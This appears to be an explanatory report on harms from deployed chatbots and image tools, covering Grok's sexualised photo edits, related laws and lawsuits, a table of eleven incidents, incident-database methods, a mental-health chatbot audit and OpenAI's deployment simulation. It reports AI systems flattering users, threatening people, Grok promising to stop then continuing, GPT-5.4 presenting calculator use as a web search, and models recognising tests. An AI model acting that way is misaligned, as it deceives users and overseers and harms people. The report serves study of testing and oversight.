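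Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated picture on a social network like any other user's post, but it does not cover every private chatbot. According to the law firm Katten, a chatbot falls outside the act if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The act might therefore not cover a private tool that makes only bikini pictures, though it would apply once somebody posted one of those pictures on X.

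### The main lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits concern xAI's own conduct, so the courts may not have to decide whether the user or Grok "made" a picture. No court is known to have ruled on these claims.

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI for negligence in New York on 15 January. She says that users had Grok undress her in several photographs, including one taken when she was 14. According to her account, quoted by PBS, Grok acknowledged her objection and promised to stop, then produced more explicit images. St. Clair says she also complained to the company. If this is accurate, xAI was warned about her case, though Grok's promise alone does not show that anyone at the company had read her objection.

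xAI countersued, alleging that St. Clair had broken its terms of service. Such a claim depends on the victim having accepted those terms. A person whose photograph a stranger took from another website may never have had any agreement with X or xAI.

The three Tennessee teenagers who sued in March want damages and a court order to stop Grok from making such images. Baltimore sued xAI the same month under consumer protection law. In June, the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI for misuse of private information over sexualised fakes of her. Her claim concerns the use of her likeness, so it may not depend on how much of the body a picture shows.

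### Do the laws cover a bikini edit?

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The crime is publication, so it may not apply to someone who makes a picture but doesn't share it. Reuters noted that the act could cover images of full nudity or explicit sex acts, but its reporters had requested neither. The act therefore probably doesn't cover a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini.

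The UK made it an offence to create a non-consensual intimate image, even if nobody shares it. Ministers announced on 12 January, during the scandal, that they would bring the offence into force, and it took effect on 6 February. It covers a bikini edit only if the picture counts as intimate, and Ofcom has said only that Grok's images "may amount" to intimate image abuse.

Canadian members of parliament amended a criminal law bill in spring 2026 to cover AI-made and "nearly nude" images. They rejected a wider proposal that would have included sexualised or humiliating scenes, such as a person in a transparent swimsuit or covered in bruises. Users had asked Grok for both kinds of picture.

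The European Union regulates the tool as well as its use. Its ban on AI systems that undress people in images, an addition to the AI Act, took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against these images, including safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

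The EU ban covers realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexual activity without explicit consent, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The wording could well cover an edit that makes clothes transparent, but it might not cover one that puts a person in an opaque bikini. This limit matters because most users who made abusive requests in the Delft study of Grok's later images did not ask for nudity outright.

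### Evidence on whether the laws work

There is little direct evidence that such laws reduce the activity. On 3 December, a day after the European ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, and a count of websites does not measure how many pictures people make. But the count does show that most of these sites had not withdrawn from Europe before the ban's scheduled start.

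Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading on their platforms. Pressuring these companies may work faster than pursuing each developer, though it would not remove websites that people can open directly.

The number of sexualised images on X fell in January, before the British offence took effect in February, so the fall does not show what a criminal law achieves. It is better evidence that a company can reduce the abuse by changing its product. Researchers could learn more about a law's effect by counting the same kinds of images before and after it begins, in that country and in one without such a law. They would also need to include private apps, since users who can no longer make a picture on X may make it elsewhere.

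## What release testing missed across the cases

The table compares the eleven best documented cases. The time to the first fix runs from the launch or change that caused the problem, unless the entry gives another starting point. "Unknown" means the company has not published the information and nobody else has established it.

| Case | Known tests | What happened | Who noticed | Time to first fix | What the fix changed |
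|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Filters, user studies, stress tests | Racist and sexist tweets | Twitter users | 16 hours | Microsoft withdrew the chatbot |
| Lensa, 2022 | Unknown | Nudes from ordinary photographs | Customers, reporters | About two weeks | Model settings; a filter to blur nudity |
| Replika, 2022–23 | Unknown | Unwanted sexual advances | Users, in app reviews | About five months after erotic selfies began | Luka restricted sexual features |
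| Bing Chat, 2023 | Trial in India, simulated hostile conversations | Threats and insults | Users, reporters | 10 days | Cap of 5 turns per session |
| My AI, 2023 | Unknown | Unsuitable advice to accounts posing as teenagers | A campaigner, a reporter | Weeks after their tests | The chatbot took account of the registered age |
| Character.AI, 2023–24 | Unknown | Romantic and sexual conversations with minors | Parents, after a death | 13 months after the first lawsuit | No open-ended conversations for under-18s |
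| Gemini, 2024 | Unknown | Message telling a student to die | The student | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Written standards; results unknown | Permission for romantic conversations with children | Reporters | Unknown | Meta deleted the examples from its standards |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Benchmarks, user trial, expert testers | Flattery, support for harmful beliefs | Users | About three days | System prompt, then the model version |
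| Grok's posts, July 2025 | None reported for the code change | Praise of Hitler, threats | X users, xAI | 16 hours | xAI switched the bot off and deleted old instructions |
| Grok's images, 2025–26 | General risk assessment; no known test of undressing requests | Millions of sexualised images | Researchers, people in the pictures | 10 to 16 days after the edit button | Only subscribers could get pictures from @Grok |

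The entry for Character.AI gives its main restriction, since the company had made smaller changes earlier.

For six of the products (Lensa, Replika, My AI, Character.AI, Gemini and Meta's chatbots), nobody outside the companies knows which tests were run or what the results were. Some companies may have tested carefully and still missed the faults, while others may hardly have looked for them.

Users, victims and reporters found most of the faults. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a similar pattern across a wider range of automated systems. Of 36 incidents with verifiable public records, 53% set off no alarm and were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. One independent researcher assembled this small sample, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

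The cases cannot show how often release testing works. When a test finds a fault and the developer fixes it, the public usually doesn't hear about it.

### Five reasons why testing did not prevent the harm

Most of the cases have several causes. The table puts each one under the reason that probably mattered most.

| Reason | Cases | Would better tests have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests did not resemble real use | Tay, Bing Chat, My AI | Yes |
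| The output was too rare to appear | Gemini | A little |
| The product changed after testing | Grok's posts | Yes, if xAI had tested the change |
| The company's standard allowed the output | Replika, Character.AI, Meta | Only after a change in the standard |
| The company knew of the risk and launched anyway | Lensa, ChatGPT, Grok's images | Only if a bad result could stop the launch |

Microsoft tested Tay with volunteers, who had no reason to coordinate an attack on it. Before launching Bing Chat, Microsoft simulated thousands of hostile conversations, but the chatbot also became hostile toward people who had asked polite questions and had written about it online. Snap's tests of My AI are unknown, but the measure Snap later published would have missed friendly advice that was dangerous for a 13-year-old.

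Gemini is the only case in which testing most likely missed the harmful output because it was rare, and even there the evidence is thin. Google called the message isolated, but people who continued the same conversation reportedly received further hostile replies. Abusive replies may have been fairly likely in that conversation and almost impossible in others. A test set that included pasted homework quizzes might have revealed the problem, but testers had no obvious reason to include them.

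OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users and xAI's code change that brought back Grok's old instructions both altered live products. OpenAI tested its update before release, but xAI has not reported testing its change. Testing it on a few hundred hostile threads would probably have exposed the fault.

Meta's written rules allowed romantic conversations. Luka published no such rule for Replika, but the app often followed flirtation with an offer of a paid subscription, so any flirting a tester reported might have been an intended feature. Character.AI is a less clear case. It let minors have open-ended conversations with romantic characters until November 2025, but users wrote many of those characters, so testing the model alone could not cover them.

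In the remaining cases, the companies had some warning. Prisma built Lensa on a model whose developer had warned of unsafe content and supplied a filter. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new ChatGPT was slightly off. xAI had the most specific warning, because a press report in May 2025 had described the same request that users later made in huge numbers.

Warnings can look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Large companies probably hear many objections before a launch, and the mistaken ones get no publicity. That is a reasonable defence for OpenAI, whose testers had only a vague impression, but a poor one for xAI, which could have checked the report by entering a one-sentence prompt.

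By this count, better tests alone would probably have prevented or reduced the harm in four of the eleven cases: Tay, Bing Chat, My AI and Grok's posts. If the complaint from India reached Microsoft's Bing team before the launch, Bing Chat belongs with the cases where the risk was already known, and the count falls to three.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 from a much larger collection of 1,331 public reports in which AI had harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor. The reports go well beyond chatbots, to systems such as self-driving taxis and a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

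Two members of the team independently coded each incident for the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, such as using a product in an unsuitable setting or breaking a regulation | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model itself | 196 | 15% |
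| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The researchers measured the coders' agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents, before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The score was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only from scores above 0.80, and a score of about 0.67 supports tentative ones at most. When a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, the coders could flag a plausible worst case. Agreement on these flags was only 0.58 on a similar scale.

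The finding that deployment failures outnumber model faults is probably more reliable than the 0.67 suggests. The coders disagreed most about whether a company had broken a social expectation or a regulation, and about whether a use was improper or malicious. Each pair of codes falls in the same row of the table, so these disagreements do not affect the totals.

The reliance on news reports is a more serious source of doubt, because they may well understate model faults. A reporter can easily discover that an app accepts 13-year-olds but seldom learns how a company trained its model. The coders also recorded only one failure per incident, even when several had contributed.

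Testing can find some "deployment failures" before release. Jiao and colleagues put Snap's My AI in this group because the trouble came from offering the chatbot to young teenagers. Snap could have discovered the problem by testing the app from a teenager's account. A test of the model alone, without the user's age, would have been much less likely to reveal it.

### How press-based records distort frequency

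*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages an event must pass to enter a public incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to a person who reports it. The database's editors or software must then pick up the report and accept it as eligible.

A shocking chatbot reply passes all these stages easily when an American user posts a screenshot of it, but a teenager's slowly growing dependence on a companion chatbot may never produce anything to report. The eleven cases above passed every stage, which is partly why they contain so many quotable messages.

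The two main databases also count incidents differently. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them in 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor listed 9,218, as well as 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to one. The AI Incident Database relies on submitted reports, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 it had received. The OECD's software groups news articles within a rolling four-day period, so an event that returns to the news a week later may count twice. In either database, one entry can describe a single reply, like Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, or a vast number of outputs, like Grok's images.

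A rise in entries could mean more press attention, more use of AI or more harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues adapted methods from epidemiology to separate these explanations.

1. The analyst defines who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count, and over what period.
2. For two periods, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure separately. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert opinion.
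3. Dividing harm by exposure shows whether each use has become more or less harmful.
4. The two trends determine the category. A problem is "escalating" if harm per use rises and exposure does not fall, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use does not, "concentrating" if fewer people face a greater risk, and "receding" if neither is rising. If the evidence is too weak, the analyst calls it "unclassifiable".

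Researchers tried the method on American users who sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
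| Estimated conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that each conversation became safer while the total harm grew, because use tripled. The method gave this "mitigating" category a probability of 58.6%, against 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". Counting only the entries could make chatbots seem six times as dangerous as before. The raw count from the OECD's monitor was even more misleading. The monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

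The estimated totals are unreliable because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and OpenAI had measured its poor responses on conversations it called "challenging". The true shares of poor responses in ordinary conversations were probably lower than 60% and 33%. The fall from one year to the next is more credible than either number, provided OpenAI measured both years the same way.

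The method works less well for deliberate abuse. Attackers do not report their attempts, and the researchers could not classify the trend in deepfake scams. For widespread harms such as sexual deepfakes, they recommend surveys and platform data instead of incident databases.

### An audit of 20,000 mental health conversations

Researchers can sample conversations directly instead of relying on the press. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues did this in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They first ran four published sets of safety tests on Ash's model and six general-purpose models, then examined 20,000 random conversations between Ash and its users, half from September 2025 and half from December.

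Two of the test sets had become too easy. Every model scored close to 100% on plainly unsafe requests and on attempts to get round the safeguards over several turns. The models still differed on another set, which had prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave potentially harmful content in 6.2% of its replies, and the others in 18% to 52%.

For the audit, a language model read each real conversation four times and flagged possible signs of suicide or self-harm. Psychologists then read the flagged conversations that Ash's safety filter had missed and confirmed a risk in 80 of them. Ash's main model had directed the user to crisis services in 77 of those 80, but not in the other three, which were all about self-harm.

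The real conversations contained language that a test author would be unlikely to invent. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its severity. The filter missed messages written only in these symbols, but the main model recognised the code and offered crisis services.

The psychologists also read 600 randomly selected conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis services in all six. By the rule of three, failures to offer these services when needed occur in at most 0.50% of all conversations. But with only six relevant conversations, the result is compatible with failure in up to 46% of those involving suicide or self-harm. The larger audit is more informative because it found three failures among the 80 conversations that the filter had missed.

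The study is an imperfect comparison of test scores with real performance because Stamatis and colleagues tested the model by itself but audited the finished product, and they scored different things in each. They audited only one company's conversations. Every user in the sample had agreed to share data for research and may differ from those who refused. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI.

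### Replaying real conversations before a release

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on real conversations before release. Its "Production Benchmarks" contain cases in which earlier models did not yet give ideal replies. OpenAI made these tests difficult because its older ones had become too easy, so error rates on the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use.

The company developed a method called deployment simulation to estimate ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

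1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades the replies for 20 known kinds, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
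5. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations and compares the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulating deployment correctly forecast whether the frequency would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

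Some forecasts were much less accurate. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large forecasting errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than simply forecasting that every rate would stay the same for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but the two methods did about equally well on average. Deployment simulation had a clearer advantage when behaviour changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

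Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, found that on most of its safety tests, the model Beam mentioned being tested about as often as it did in real use.

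Replaying earlier conversations through a new model before release would have helped with some of the eleven cases. With the April 2025 version of ChatGPT, it would have produced flattering replies before the launch, but OpenAI would still have needed to treat flattery as a fault. A product such as Lensa has no earlier conversations to replay. Gemini's message may have been too rare to catch this way, since OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

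Long conversations are also hard to forecast because the new model writes only one reply, and the earlier replies come from the old model. If the new model tends to get worse after its own mistakes, as some of the drift experiments suggest, the forecast will miss part of that decline. OpenAI saw no meaningful improvement in the forecast when it simulated several turns, but it describes those experiments as preliminary.

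Privacy rules limit which conversations OpenAI can replay. It uses only those from people whose settings allow it to improve its models with their data, leaves out temporary chats and business accounts, and publishes only totals. These exclusions may remove some of the most sensitive conversations, since a person could well choose a temporary chat to discuss suicide. For technical reasons, OpenAI also excluded conversations with attached files, so readers can learn little from the published results about edits of users' photographs.

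Outsiders cannot see the private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time. That is accurate enough for outsiders to spot common faults in ordinary conversations, but the forecasts were far worse for tasks that involved tool use.

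OpenAI also looks for faults after release in conversations where the user's mood gets worse. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This method is poorly suited to finding faults that users enjoy, such as flattery.

Tests that predict a problem help only if someone acts on the results. In tests on realistic conversations, GPT-5.5 gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human more often, but it improved greatly in other areas. OpenAI thought grading errors might explain the bad results and planned to investigate. A critic replied in *GPT-5.5 The System Card* that a developer without time to check its tests has to assume the worst.

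### Release reviews in December 2026

Companies still make most of the decisions to release their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders accepted or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In November 2026, the company announced that a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

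Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety and security measures had to keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Governments and outside experts play a growing but limited role in these decisions. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme under an order by President Trump. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported an agreement on 6 December with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The agreement also sets dates in January for control standards and reviews by company boards. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three state laws in the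 table. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covers the newer Californian proposals.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US government review before release | Voluntary; OpenAI agreed in June |
| Outside safety auditors | Six companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January; requires published safety frameworks and incident reports |
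| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 with similar duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in January 2027; yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Californian plans for independent monitors and emergency shutdowns | Proposals only |

Few of these measures were designed for threats, sexual messages or nude images made from people's photographs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under California's SB 53 and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the California and New York reporting duties apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. These duties probably would not have required a report in any of the eleven cases. They also do not apply to most companies that build a product on another company's model, as Snap did with My AI and toymakers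 do now.

Narrower laws fill part of the gap, such as California's rules for companion chatbots and the EU's ban on undressing tools. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and backed California bills on independent assessments and youth protection.

### Is it fair to test on the public?

Developers argue that some failures appear only in public use. Microsoft's executives defended the launch of Bing Chat this way, and some evidence supports the general claim. No test author would have invented the Ash user's private code. OpenAI's replayed conversations would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator, but OpenAI had those conversations only because the public had already used an earlier model. OpenAI also considerably improved its models' replies about self-harm during 2025, while millions of people were using the models.

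Delaying a release for more testing can also harm people. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment. If a chatbot can help some of the others, they go without that help while testing continues.

Critics reply that the public did not agree to be testers. A user who accepts the terms of service may not know that the developer expects to find serious faults after launch. Children are in a weaker position because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, the harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms or chose the settings, and may have no way to seek redress.

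Chatbots and image apps can harm bystanders who have never used them. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial undressing app to make fake nudes of girls there. The girls had never used the app, so nothing in its terms or settings could have protected them. The lawyer threatened in Grok's output and the women whose photographs Grok altered had no say in xAI's launches either.

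The developers' argument is much stronger for rare faults than for common ones. A company can probably find a fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 by testing about 3,000 conversations with volunteers, without exposing millions of people. A one-in-a-million fault takes about three million conversations to find, and by then about three people will have received the harmful reply. If only one recipient in ten reports it, about 30 people will have received it by the time the company finds out. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reply could do to them. Lensa's nudes and Grok's edits were far more common than one in a million.

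Volunteers can agree to take risks themselves, as the people who shared their Ash conversations agreed to research, but they cannot consent for a stranger in a photograph. Testers can instead use pictures of people who have consented, as Reuters' reporters did when they tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another.
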